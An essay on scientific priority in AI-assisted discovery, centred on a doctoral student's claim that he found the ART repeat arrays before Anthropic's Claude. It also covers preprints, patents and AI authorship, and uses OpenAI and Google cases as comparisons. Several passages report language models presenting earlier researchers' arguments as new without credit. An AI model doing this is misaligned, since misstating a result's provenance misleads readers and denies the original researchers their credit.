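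Vale and Hyman's example, Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, is also the best precedent for Mestre. In 1858 Wallace sent Darwin a manuscript containing the theory of natural selection, which Darwin had worked out about twenty years earlier but not published. Darwin's friends Charles Lyell and Joseph Hooker arranged for a scientific society in London to hear Wallace's paper together with extracts from an essay Darwin had written in 1844 and a letter from 1857. Hooker had read the essay years before, so he could vouch for it. Darwin therefore received credit for unpublished work, though Vale and Hyman, like Wallace, attribute his greater fame to the evidence in *On the Origin of Species*.

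Colleagues who read Mestre's drafts in 2025 could vouch for his earlier work, as Hooker did for Darwin. But Darwin had extracts from his unpublished writing read in public within two weeks of receiving Wallace's manuscript, and he published *On the Origin of Species* the following year. Mestre would also need to publish before other biologists could decide how much credit his work deserves.

Vale and Hyman set four conditions for a valid disclosure:

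- it includes all the data and a written interpretation;
- it describes the methods fully enough for others to repeat the work;
- it appears in a stable and widely recognised venue;
- it carries a date.

Mestre's files might meet every condition except the third, disclosure. Under this definition he has disclosed nothing, however good his records are. Typing a finding into Claude does not count as disclosure because other scientists can't read it there.

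Anthropic's case is better but not perfect. It published its report on 23 September only on its own website, where it could change or remove the page at any time, and posted a permanent copy on bioRxiv on 11 October. On a strict reading, Mestre could have become the first to disclose by posting a preprint during those 18 days. Hardly any biologist would have accepted that, because everyone interested had already read Anthropic's report.

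Validation has also begun, with Ginkgo's test of the enzymes, which could not have happened while the arrays were known only in private.

### What each side could claim in practice

Scientists have several ways to protect someone who makes a discovery early, or to reduce the harm of being scooped (beaten to publication).

ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes preprints in biology, says a preprint clearly establishes priority in physics because it is dated, public and widely cited. At its meeting in February 2016, biologists, funders and journals agreed that preprints should do the same in the life sciences. Some biologists still worry that competitors will ignore a preprint, whereas physicists, according to Vale and Hyman, check the new ones every morning. Anthropic can claim priority this way, but Mestre can't. If he had posted a two-page note about the arrays in 2025, their positions would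 have been reversed. However, he would have had to publish a pattern without a function, which Lucas Harrington later criticised Anthropic for doing.

**Conference talks.** Vale and Hyman write that a talk could once establish priority, when a whole field fit into one meeting. They no longer consider talks reliable for this, because a talk or poster rarely includes enough data and leaves no permanent record. If one of the specialists Seth Shipman had in mind presented these systems at a conference, that person would have a weak claim to priority. Anthropic would still have to mention the talk if its scientists had heard it.

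An author can credit unpublished work as a personal communication, naming the person who reported it and the date. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many biomedical journals follow, tells authors to get that person's written permission and confirmation that the account is accurate. Even if Anthropic did not know of Mestre's work in September, by 11 October it had known of his claim for at least two weeks, so the duty to acknowledge him applied to the bioRxiv version. A fair acknowledgment would say that Mestre reports having observed the arrays by 2025, which wouldn't require Anthropic to agree that he was first.

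An accepted dissertation is public, permanent and dated, so it can establish priority from the day the university releases it. Mestre's will be released after Anthropic's announcement. It can still present the work as an independent finding, which examiners usually accept when someone else has published first.

**Sealed records.** The French Academy of Sciences has long accepted sealed letters, which the author can have opened if a dispute arises. The digital equivalent is a hash, a short string calculated from a file. The string doesn't reveal the file's contents, but anyone who later receives the file can check that it produces the same string. If Mestre had published a hash of his notes in 2025, he could prove what he knew by then. Publishing the hash still wouldn't count as disclosure, because nobody could have learned anything about his work from it.

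**Joint publication.** Two groups that discover they have the same result can merge their papers or ask a journal to publish them side by side. In July 2026, two teams submitted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography three hours apart. A doctoral student who knew both teams put them in touch, and UCSB Computer Science's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* reports that they have discussed combining the proofs for a conference. Mestre and Anthropic could arrange companion papers, since the ART report has not been through peer review. His team would be published alongside Anthropic, and Anthropic would get independent confirmation of its finding. Both sides would need some trust, and Mestre has already stopped using Claude.

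### Journals that protect scooped authors

A doctoral student may care less about being named the discoverer than about whether four years of work can still become a paper. In the eLife editorial *Scientific Publishing*, Marder describes students and professors who were devastated when another laboratory scooped them. She also describes others who rushed out a study without the necessary controls because they feared being scooped, and writes that "being first should never take priority over doing it right."

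Several journals have turned this view into policy. eLife's editors judge a paper on its merits even if a similar one came out a few weeks or months before. PLOS Biology announced in 2018 that it would consider scooped papers for six months after the competing paper appeared, reasoning that a second, independent study makes a result more reliable. EMBO Press doesn't reject a manuscript because someone else publishes similar findings during review, and it has extended this protection to authors who first post a preprint.

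At PLOS Biology, the six months normally run from the rival's publication. If the journal counted the bioRxiv posting, Mestre would have until about 11 April 2027. If it counted only a peer-reviewed paper, the six months would not have started. Either way, he could publish a full account, perhaps including the system's function, which Anthropic has not established. The same policies would protect Anthropic if his paper got through review first.

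These policies protect a researcher's chance to publish, but they don't settle who was first or make up for the attention that went to Anthropic in September. They do weaken the argument that Mestre has lost everything by waiting. They also fit Merton's view that it is useful for several people to make the same discovery. According to the Turku account, he thought this made the discovery more likely to enter common knowledge quickly.

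### Two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A month after the ART announcement, Anthropic was itself second to publish a result, this one about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of on-off variables can satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. With *n* variables there are $2^n$ settings to try. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed *c* above zero. Under this hypothesis, a better algorithm might make *c* smaller but could not reduce it to zero.

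In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps. The fraction multiplying *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so for large enough inputs the algorithm takes fewer than $2^{cn}$ steps for any positive *c*.

| Event | OpenAI | Anthropic |
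|---|---|---|
| Model finds an algorithm | 16 October, according to Novaknown | 16 October |
| Company makes the result public | 26 October | Later on 26 October, California time |

Anthropic's date comes from a provenance statement in its paper, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). According to the statement, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input, and people then helped improve the presentation. The repository Hexagon dates the paper 27 October, but the paper appeared there shortly after 10 p.m. on 26 October, San Francisco time. OpenAI's discovery date comes from a news report, Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

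OpenAI disclosed hours before Anthropic. If Novaknown is right, the models found their algorithms on the same day, which would make the discoveries a tie. Comparing Anthropic's date of finding with OpenAI's date of release would misleadingly put Anthropic ten days ahead.

People make the same mistake with ART when they compare the date Mestre found it with the date Anthropic announced it, because Claude must have found it some time before the announcement on 23 September. The fair comparison is between the day the Copenhagen group noticed the arrays and the day of Claude's session. On Mestre's dates he would still be ahead, but by less than the announcement date suggests.

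Novaknown, citing Science, reports that OpenAI's first version of the proof was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent the ten days before publication rewriting it. Other researchers can do little with a proof nobody can follow, which is another reason to give weight to disclosure.

Priority also depends on how precisely one defines the result. Both papers give the same bound on the running time. Using Lean, software that verifies proofs step by step, OpenAI checked a slightly weaker bound that is still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic's Lean proof covers its main theorem. OpenAI was first with the refutation, while Anthropic has a claim to the first machine-checked proof of the sharper bound. One could likewise give separate credit for ART's enzyme, array and partner gene.

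Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs of OpenAI's result within days, and Computational Complexity, a blog by Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, recommends starting with O'Donnell's. OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT to study its proof. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, so the result matters for theory but not for solving real problems. Students may learn the refutation from O'Donnell's version but associate it with OpenAI, which announced it first and recruited the best-known reviewers.

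In its provenance statement, Anthropic calls OpenAI's result independent and concurrent. It doesn't claim to have been first, but it asks readers to give weight to a private date, 16 October, which outsiders can't check. Mestre wants something similar for his own private date, and Anthropic would find it hard to object in principle. It could use similar wording in the ART paper. The two cases still differ greatly in practice, because Anthropic published its full algorithm on the same day as OpenAI, and Mestre had published nothing on the arrays when the dispute began.

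The two labs also used different models, which makes their independence easier to accept than in the cryptography case. *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* (Hall, 2026) reports that both teams had heard the open question at the same institute in Berkeley and gave it to the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Seyoon Ragavan, a student at MIT, redirected the model every two hours. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai ran it inside a custom system that pursued and criticised possible solutions. Neither team drew on the other, so each can call its work independent. But because they got their answers from the same model, their agreement doesn't amount to two separate confirmations, and it seems reasonable to count the model's idea once.

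### What patent law would do with the same facts

Patent offices decide priority by written rules. Until March 2013, an American applicant could win by proving an earlier date of invention, which is why laboratory notebooks mattered so much in the fight over the CRISPR patents. The United States now gives priority to the first inventor to file, as most other countries already did. Mestre's drafts would help him much less with a patent today than in 2012.

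An invention must also be new compared with the prior art, roughly everything available to the public before the filing date. Private drafts and chats with Claude don't count, but obscure public material can. An American appeals court accepted a doctoral thesis catalogued in a single German university library as a publication in 1986, and a poster displayed for about three days in 2004. A conference poster on ART could therefore defeat a patent even if biologists thought it contained too little to establish priority.

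Anthropic created prior art against everyone when it published its announcement on 23 September. In Europe an applicant normally has to file before any public disclosure, including their own. In the United States inventors have a year to file after their own disclosure, which would give Anthropic until 23 September 2027. Mestre would not ordinarily get that year, because the disclosure wasn't his. But American law makes an exception if whoever published the material got it, directly or indirectly, from the inventor. Here, whether anything was taken would also affect who could claim the invention, because Mestre might still be able to file if his chats did reach Claude.

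ART itself would be hard to patent anyway. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that a natural piece of DNA doesn't become patentable just because someone isolates it. An applicant must also name a specific and practical use, and an appeals court refused patents on maize gene fragments in 2005 for lack of one. A tool built from ART would be a better candidate, and its inventor might be someone outside both groups.

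Patent offices normally keep applications secret for 18 months after the first filing. If Anthropic or the Copenhagen team filed just before the announcement, the application would ordinarily become public in about March 2028.

Claude can't be the inventor on such an application. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to name his AI system DABUS as an inventor in many countries, and lost in the American federal courts, at the UK Supreme Court and at the European Patent Office. The US patent office's guidance of November 2025 treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and requires a person to have conceived the invention, which means forming a definite idea of the complete, working invention. The more Anthropic's publicity credits Claude, the harder it may become to identify a person who conceived whatever Claude contributed.

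### Whether an AI system should get the credit

Journals have mostly settled the narrower matter of authorship. The ICMJE requires an author to have contributed substantially to the work, helped to write or revise the paper, approved the final version and accepted responsibility for it. Since 2023 it has also told journals to have authors disclose how they used AI, and not to list chatbots as authors because chatbots can't take responsibility. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, takes the same position and adds that an AI system can't declare conflicts of interest or sign a copyright agreement. bioRxiv also doesn't allow AI tools as authors. In December 2022 its sister server medRxiv posted a paper that listed ChatGPT as an author, but the version a journal published two months later did not.

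The ART report follows these rules and lists six human authors. Mestre wouldn't qualify as an author under the rules either, since he neither wrote nor approved the report. He could ask for a citation or an acknowledgement at most.

Outside journals, practice varies. 凤凰网's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Claude is the only named author of Anthropic's 3-SAT paper. Hexagon lists Anthropic as the contributor and attaches two labels, "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts". Those labels are more informative than an author list because they show whether any person can answer questions about the proof.

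The main argument for crediting an AI system is accuracy. Both cryptography papers say that the model supplied the core ideas, and leaving that out would have misled readers. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* makes the same argument about an OpenAI model's disproof of a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős, which it calls the first truly impactful contribution for which AI must get explicit credit. If the 949 sessions went as Anthropic describes, leaving Claude out of the ART story would be equally misleading.

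But scientific credit is also a reward, and the argument for rewarding Claude is much weaker. In Merton's account, scientists give up their discoveries in exchange for recognition, which leads to jobs and grants. Claude has no career to advance, so the benefit goes to the company that sells it. Saying that "Claude discovered" something tells readers about the method but also advertises the product. A sensible approach would be to describe in detail what Claude did and give the reward to the people who can be held responsible for the result.

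The descriptions can be unreliable. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) worries that once universities use AI disclosures to judge researchers, people will write them carefully and perhaps misleadingly. A job candidate has a reason to understate the AI's part, while Anthropic has a reason to overstate it, because its product looks better if Claude did more of the work. Fortnow also asks whether universities will end up rewarding good prompting and access to expensive models. He recommends guidelines from a group of theorists who want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's papers from July 2026 onwards, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

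A rule like that might suit someone like Mestre, who has spent years on a few enzymes and could explain them at a blackboard, but it would not give him back the topic. Anne Broadbent, a cryptographer at the University of Ottawa who helped formulate the problem the two teams solved in July, has said she would normally assign such work to her graduate students.

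## Other AI findings that turned out to overlap with earlier work

Other scientists had recognised their own work in AI companies' announcements before Mestre did. Since early 2025, specialists have found precursors to several AI results, in fields from number theory to eye disease. Some were published papers that the people making the announcement had overlooked, and others were published papers that the model had probably learned from and could reuse without naming a source. A few, like Mestre's, were unpublished. The date of a published paper usually settles who was first, leaving only a dispute about citation. Unpublished work has no public date to settle this, and people also ask how the model could have obtained it.

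### Published work that the announcement missed

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which the British mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. In October 2025 Mark Sellke of OpenAI wrote that the company's model GPT-5 had identified ten of these problems that were "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers echoed the claim, which readers could easily take to mean that the model had produced the proofs itself.

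Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already solved the problems. Weil deleted his post and apologised, saying he had misunderstood Sellke's post. Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, agreed that the model had found only existing solutions but said finding them was still valuable because the mathematical literature is so hard to search.

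Bubeck had a point, since over the following months AI tools helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column, mostly by finding old papers. The model had worked as intended in October, and the error came from people who described problems "listed as open" as "previously unsolved". Anthropic's statement that it was "not aware of any previously published work" on ART is like Bloom's use of "open", since both describe what somebody knows. The announcement's claim that Claude was the first to notice is closer to Weil's post.

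In May 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco, made the narrower claim that nobody had previously proposed the drug ripasudil for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Its system Robin, a group of AI agents that search papers and analyse data, had proposed treating the disease by helping the cells behind the retina to clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do this. Human researchers tested the drugs on cultured cells and gave Robin the results. In a later round Robin picked ripasudil, which Japanese doctors already use as an eye drop for glaucoma.

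That may be literally true, but similar ideas were already in print. Ripasudil blocks an enzyme called ROCK. In 2015 a group at Harvard linked ROCK to macular degeneration and suggested it as a target for treatment, though its experiments mostly concerned the wet form of the disease, in which new blood vessels damage the retina. Laboratories had also used ROCK inhibitors for years when growing retinal cells. A specialist might therefore have seen ripasudil as a sensible next candidate. Robin added the match between this drug and the dry form, plus a reason to expect it to work. FutureHouse's cell experiments support that reason but can't show whether the drops would help a patient.

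Anthropic similarly claims that ART is a new combination built around a known enzyme. Unlike with ART, though, anyone can look up how close earlier researchers came to Robin's idea.

### Published work that the model had learned from

At the start of August 2026, OpenAI released ten results by Astra, a model it was still testing. The tokens had cost about $2,000. In its press release, the company said the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Within a week, Howlett reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that two of the most exciting results relied on recent ideas from other people.

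One result improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of 1,000 dimensions or more. Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, recognised the proof's central argument from a paper he had published with a collaborator in 2016. OpenAI's manuscript presented the argument as new. Miller told Howlett that the company was ignoring earlier work "in a deliberate way" and that this pointed to research misconduct.

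The other finding concerns groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Mathematicians had wondered for years whether every group is "sofic", which roughly means that simpler, finite structures can approximate it. Astra showed that at least one group is not. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge was stunned until he and his colleagues read the proof as they would a human's and found that its key step combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology, who co-authored both papers, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

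The sphere-packing complaint is more serious because the manuscript itself left out Miller's paper, an omission that a better press release would not have fixed. In the other case, Fournier-Facio said that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in the paper, and he blamed the publicity. OpenAI later corrected the wording of its press release.

*On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations*, a statement on Yeshiva University's website, argues that the 2016 paper "was surely used in training", since nothing else would explain how similar the passages are. It adds that the literature on this technique is so small that OpenAI could hardly have overlooked the paper. The first argument is plausible, because AI companies routinely train on public preprints, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it. The second is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the training data. If a few hours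 in a library would have turned up the paper, failing to cite it was careless whether or not the model was trained on it.

"Deliberate" is harder to support. A language model can reproduce an argument without any record of where it came from, and the people who edit the manuscript may honestly think the argument is new. But OpenAI had accepted responsibility for the manuscripts. It wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff helped prepare them and that "attribution should honestly reflect how a result was produced". OpenAI was explaining why it would not put a human name on a proof by an AI system. Miller's complaint is about a different duty, naming the people whose ideas the system used.

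These examples came to light because experts happened to read closely. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tried to measure how common the problem is. They gave 13 experts 50 research proposals written by language models on AI research topics, and told them to look for an existing paper that each proposal might have come from. Earlier studies had instead asked reviewers to judge novelty in good faith, and in one of them 79 researchers rated a model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts.

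The experts judged that 24% of the proposals either paraphrased an existing paper, matching its method step by step, or borrowed heavily from one. The researchers then checked these cases with the source papers' authors. None of these proposals credited its source, and automatic plagiarism detectors mostly failed to catch the copying. Only a small fraction of the rest seemed completely new.

With only 50 proposals, the true rate could lie anywhere from about 14% to 37%, assuming they were a random sample. The models also date from 2024, and a proposal can be wrong without consequence, whereas anyone can see ART's repeats in the DNA, so the figure doesn't mean that ART has a one in four chance of being copied. The contrast with the earlier study is more useful because it shows that reviewers who are not looking for a precursor tend to miss it, even in their own field. A favourable comment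 from a specialist who read the ART preprint is therefore weak evidence that nobody had seen the system before.

### Unpublished work

A model can reach a result it has never seen. Bubeck tested this in August 2025 with an optimisation paper too recent to be in GPT-5's training data. He gave the model an earlier version of the paper and asked it to improve a theorem. GPT-5 did so, but its bound was weaker than the one human mathematicians had reached in the final version. A model that had memorised the final version would presumably have given the stronger bound.

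Google ran a similar test in biology, using a result that only José Penadés's team knew. Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, studies phage satellites, pieces of DNA that depend on phages to spread. Some satellites build their own protein shell but have no tail, the part a phage uses to attach to a cell. A tail normally fits only certain bacteria, so the team had wondered why the same satellites appear in different species. After years of work, the team found that the shells pick up tails from many kinds of phage, which lets them enter many kinds of bacteria.

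The team had not yet published this when Penadés put the question to Google's AI co-scientist, a system of agents that propose hypotheses and rank them against each other. Within two days it returned his team's answer as its top suggestion. Surprised, Penadés asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not. Google introduced the system in February 2025 and described the result as a rediscovery of unpublished work, so there was no dispute over priority. The team released its own preprint at about the same time, and the journal Cell later published the experiments.

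In March, New Scientist reported that Google's system had received a 2023 paper by Penadés's team, whose title already said that these satellites steal phage tails to spread. The first news reports had made it sound as if the system started from nothing. When they wrote the paper, the researchers thought that a satellite could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. The system had to drop that restriction, and Penadés's question hinted that something must let the satellites cross between species. Penadés said that the pieces had all been in print and that the system had put them together. That is useful, but it is a smaller step than the comparison of the system's two days with the team's decade suggests.

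The closest parallel to ART came on 8 September 2026, two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, when OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize problems. The question is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, with the speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The same day, Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that the company denied any tie to other people's research.

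Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, had spent about a year on related questions. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) sets out the dates:

- 15 August: the pair obtained their main results, on two related sets of fluid equations.
- 22 August: Lean verified the first of their AI-generated proofs.
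- 1 September: OpenAI heard rumours that two Millennium problems had fallen, and started its agents.
- 3 September: Buckmaster, having learned that word of the pair's progress had reached OpenAI, contacted the company.
- 5 September: the agents reached their result, after 88 hours.

Roughly 10,000 agents worked at once and produced about 130 billion tokens of output, some 600 times as many as Anthropic's whole search for ART processed. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been using OpenAI's Codex throughout. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which Buckmaster says he asked whether the model had been trained on their sessions, which contained all their drafts. OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data. When he asked again about training, he got no answer.

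Bubeck told Scientific American (2026), "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models." His statement does not address training. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, reports that OpenAI was more candid in its first account, conceding that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The company's later investigation ruled out their recent Codex activity, which made this possibility less likely but did not fully exclude it. There is no evidence that the pair's drafts contributed to the proof.

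OpenAI says it started its agents because of the rumours, so some information did pass between the two sides. Knowing that a famous problem may have been solved is very useful to a competitor, even without any of the proof, because it shows where to direct computing power. According to Willison, OpenAI then offered to let Buckmaster publish first or write the paper about OpenAI's result, but it would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a rival. The participants disagree about what they said to each other.

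Terence Tao was one of 25 Fields Medal winners who soon signed a declaration on competition between AI companies. In remarks that Willison reprinted, he warned that even a rumour about somebody's project can now draw "a massive amount of AI-powered effort" to it, and that researchers may stop sharing promising directions. Biologists have somewhat less reason to fear this, because unexamined genomes are far more plentiful than good open problems, but a doctoral student with only one system to write up is as vulnerable as any mathematician.

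ART also appears to belong with the unpublished cases, because nobody has so far pointed to a published description of the repeat array, but it differs from the other two in important ways.

| | Google and Penadés | OpenAI and Navier–Stokes | Anthropic and ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company know of the earlier work before its search? | Yes, the search was a test against it | Yes, by rumour | No sign of it |
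| Had the earlier team put drafts into the company's AI? | No sign of it, and Google denied having access to his computer | Yes, into Codex | Yes, into Claude |
| What was already in print? | That the satellites steal tails | Work by other mathematicians on fluids under an outside force | The enzyme |

Mestre and Buckmaster had both typed unpublished work into a product of the company that then announced an overlapping result. Mestre's case is better for Anthropic in one respect, because no rumour is known to have prompted its search. But Google knew whose result its system had matched and said so from the start, while Anthropic's online introduction still described ART as Claude's discovery a month after Mestre had objected.

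If one of the specialists Seth Shipman had in mind turns out to have mentioned the arrays in print, ART would instead count as a case of missed published work, or of published work that the model had learned from.

### Results that held up

Some AI results have held up when checked by the person best placed to spot earlier work. Henry Yuen, a computer scientist at Columbia University, proved a theorem in 2016 about games in which two players share entangled quantum particles but can't talk. He showed that when they play many copies of a game at once, their chance of winning them all shrinks as the number of copies grows, but at a slower rate than the exponential one researchers expected. Proving the exponential rate remained one of his favourite problems.

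An OpenAI model then proved the exponential rate. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen wrote that the proof starts where his paper stopped and gets past the limits of his method with techniques he had not used. A month earlier he had tried the problem on GPT-5.5, which made little progress. Yuen had more reason than anyone to notice if the model had only repackaged his argument. In the ART case, no earlier researcher has similarly confirmed that the AI went beyond their work. Mestre knows the enzymes well enough to judge, but he says the finding is the same as his own.

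In May 2026 another OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about points on a flat surface. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points grows only slightly faster than *n*, and the model found arrangements with many more pairs. The combinatorialist Noga Alon, in a comment that OpenAI published, called the result "an outstanding achievement" and said that nearly everyone in the field had thought about the problem. It is very unlikely that all of them would have missed a published counterexample.

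But in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Wood said the literature contained "very similar ideas" that the proof did not credit. She said a human who knew of those papers and left them out would be guilty of professional malpractice. Alon and Wood can both be right, because Alon was judging the answer and Wood the ideas behind it. A proof can reach a new answer and still need to cite earlier work with similar ideas.

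### The October releases

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 its model had attempted, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI counted 63% as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said a human would have earned "an instant Fields Medal" for one of the proofs, The Straits Times reported in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026).

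OpenAI took more care after August. It wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had put the papers in a public repository with procedures for revisions and citations, and had consulted an advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. It also promised better citations in future releases. Leech and colleagues found that within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which they consider normal for research at this level.

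This arrangement makes it easier to add a missing reference, but someone still has to notice that it is missing. In August, experts took several days to find the problems in ten results. At that rate, checking hundreds of results would take them months of unpaid work on the company's papers. Lean doesn't help find missing references. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, which can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions but not that it is new.

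Mathematicians also objected to other things. Сизов (2026), in *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам*, a Ukrainian news report, compares the release with recommendations the advisory group had published in late September. The group's first request was that companies stop testing hard mathematical problems on their own private models, and OpenAI said openly that it was doing this. The group also asked for an account of how the models reached their results, and OpenAI supplied one for only ten of the 719 manuscripts that Сизов counts. Asked about the release, the group said only that the mathematical community would have to judge how well the company had followed the recommendations.

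Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that outsiders knew nothing about the procedure, the training or the failure rate. He overstated the last point, since the repository included figures on how many problems the model had attempted. He was right about the training, which matters most for tracing ideas. When a proof comes without its prompt or any summary of the model's reasoning, readers can compare it with the literature but can't see what the model started from. Anthropic has described the search for ART in much more detail.

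OpenAI changed its approach again on 26 October, when it announced three more discoveries, including the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described OpenAI's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that people still had to turn into understanding. OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to study each result and advise on how to release it.

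The shepherds are an improvement, because experts in a field are the people most likely to recognise a borrowed argument, and in August they saw the proofs only after the press release. Calling the manuscripts "raw research data" is less convincing. It implies that nobody should expect full references yet, just as nobody expects them in a table of measurements. But the manuscripts also gave OpenAI a public date, and therefore a claim to have been first. A company that wants the priority a published paper brings should cite earlier work as a paper must, or wait to claim priority until the experts have finished looking.

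## What AI labs can check before announcing a discovery

A week before the ART announcement, Nature published an editorial on AI companies and scientific credit. According to 张, it called on the companies to work with scientists on a transparent way of recognising contributions, to have results independently verified and to acknowledge earlier work. A lab can do much of this before it announces anything, and the first steps take little effort. How much checking it needs depends on what it wants to claim. A lab has to search papers before it can say that it found no earlier one, but no search can establish that its model was first, because other people may have unpublished results in their private files.

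### Papers, patents and databases

An automated literature search now costs very little. In June 2026, a scientist at the University of Virginia tried Claude Science, Anthropic's new desktop research program, on a literature review and a data analysis. *Test Driving Claude Science* (2026) reports that the two prompts used up a session's allowance and about $50 more. For the review, the program searched OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly papers, and returned spreadsheets of papers and a summary. The scientist skimmed the analysis code and disagreed with some of the program's choices, so an expert still has to check the results.

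Claude's agent had also searched the literature before it filed ART, but keywords are a poor way to look for a system that has no name, and searching by sequence would be better. Europe PMC, a free archive of biology papers, identifies database identifiers in the text of papers. A lab could list the identifiers for the ART enzymes and their close relatives, then read every paper that mentions one of them. This might take a biologist a few days, and could turn up an author who noted the repeats in passing. The lab should search patents in a similar way, because biotechnology companies file long lists of sequences that they never discuss in journals, although most applications from the previous 18 months would still be secret.

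Genome databases can also contain observations that nobody wrote up. In GenBank, the American public archive, the people who deposit a genome can label its features, including repeats. If someone had labelled an ART array, the label would be a public, dated record of it. A short script could check all the known ART genomes in an afternoon. But software adds many of these labels automatically, so a label wouldn't show that anyone had connected the repeats with the enzyme. A missing label would show even less. The search would also miss any genomes that groups are keeping private until they publish, which GenBank allows.

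Theses and conference abstracts take longer to search, since universities embargo some theses and many meetings give their abstract books only to attendees. Recul points out that Mestre's claim rests on unpublished doctoral work, so a thesis search would not have found it. Abstracts look more promising because, if Seth Shipman is right that many specialists know of these systems, one of them may well have presented the arrays on a poster. Someone could probably collect the abstract books of the main phage and CRISPR meetings since 2022 in a week or two, mostly by writing to the organisers.

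### How well AI systems judge novelty

A lab that produces hundreds of candidate findings will want a model to do the first round of checking. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested seven existing automated checks and one of their own, ClaimNov, on 1,060 research proposals. They had a model rewrite each of 95 recent machine-learning papers as four proposals that looked new. The lightest rewrite changed only the voice, and the heaviest rebuilt the argument from a different theoretical starting point. Each check compared the proposal with up to 20 papers.

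A good check should reject a disguised paper when the original is in the pool and accept it when the original is missing. It should also accept ideas that were new at the time, so Liu and colleagues added 400 model-written ideas that researchers later published at least in part. The table shows five of the checks, including a filter from Chenglei Si and colleagues, who had compared a model's research ideas with experts' ideas.

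| Check | Disguised papers rejected (of 380) | Same proposals rejected with the original removed | New ideas wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' filter | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

Si and colleagues' filter has a perfect score in the first column because it rejects nearly everything. ScholarEval rejects nothing at the cut-off Liu and colleagues chose. Only CoI-Agent and ClaimNov are useful. Each final verdict from ClaimNov costs about one cent, so judging all 19 reports from the ART search would cost about 20 cents, plus the cost of comparing each claim with earlier ones.

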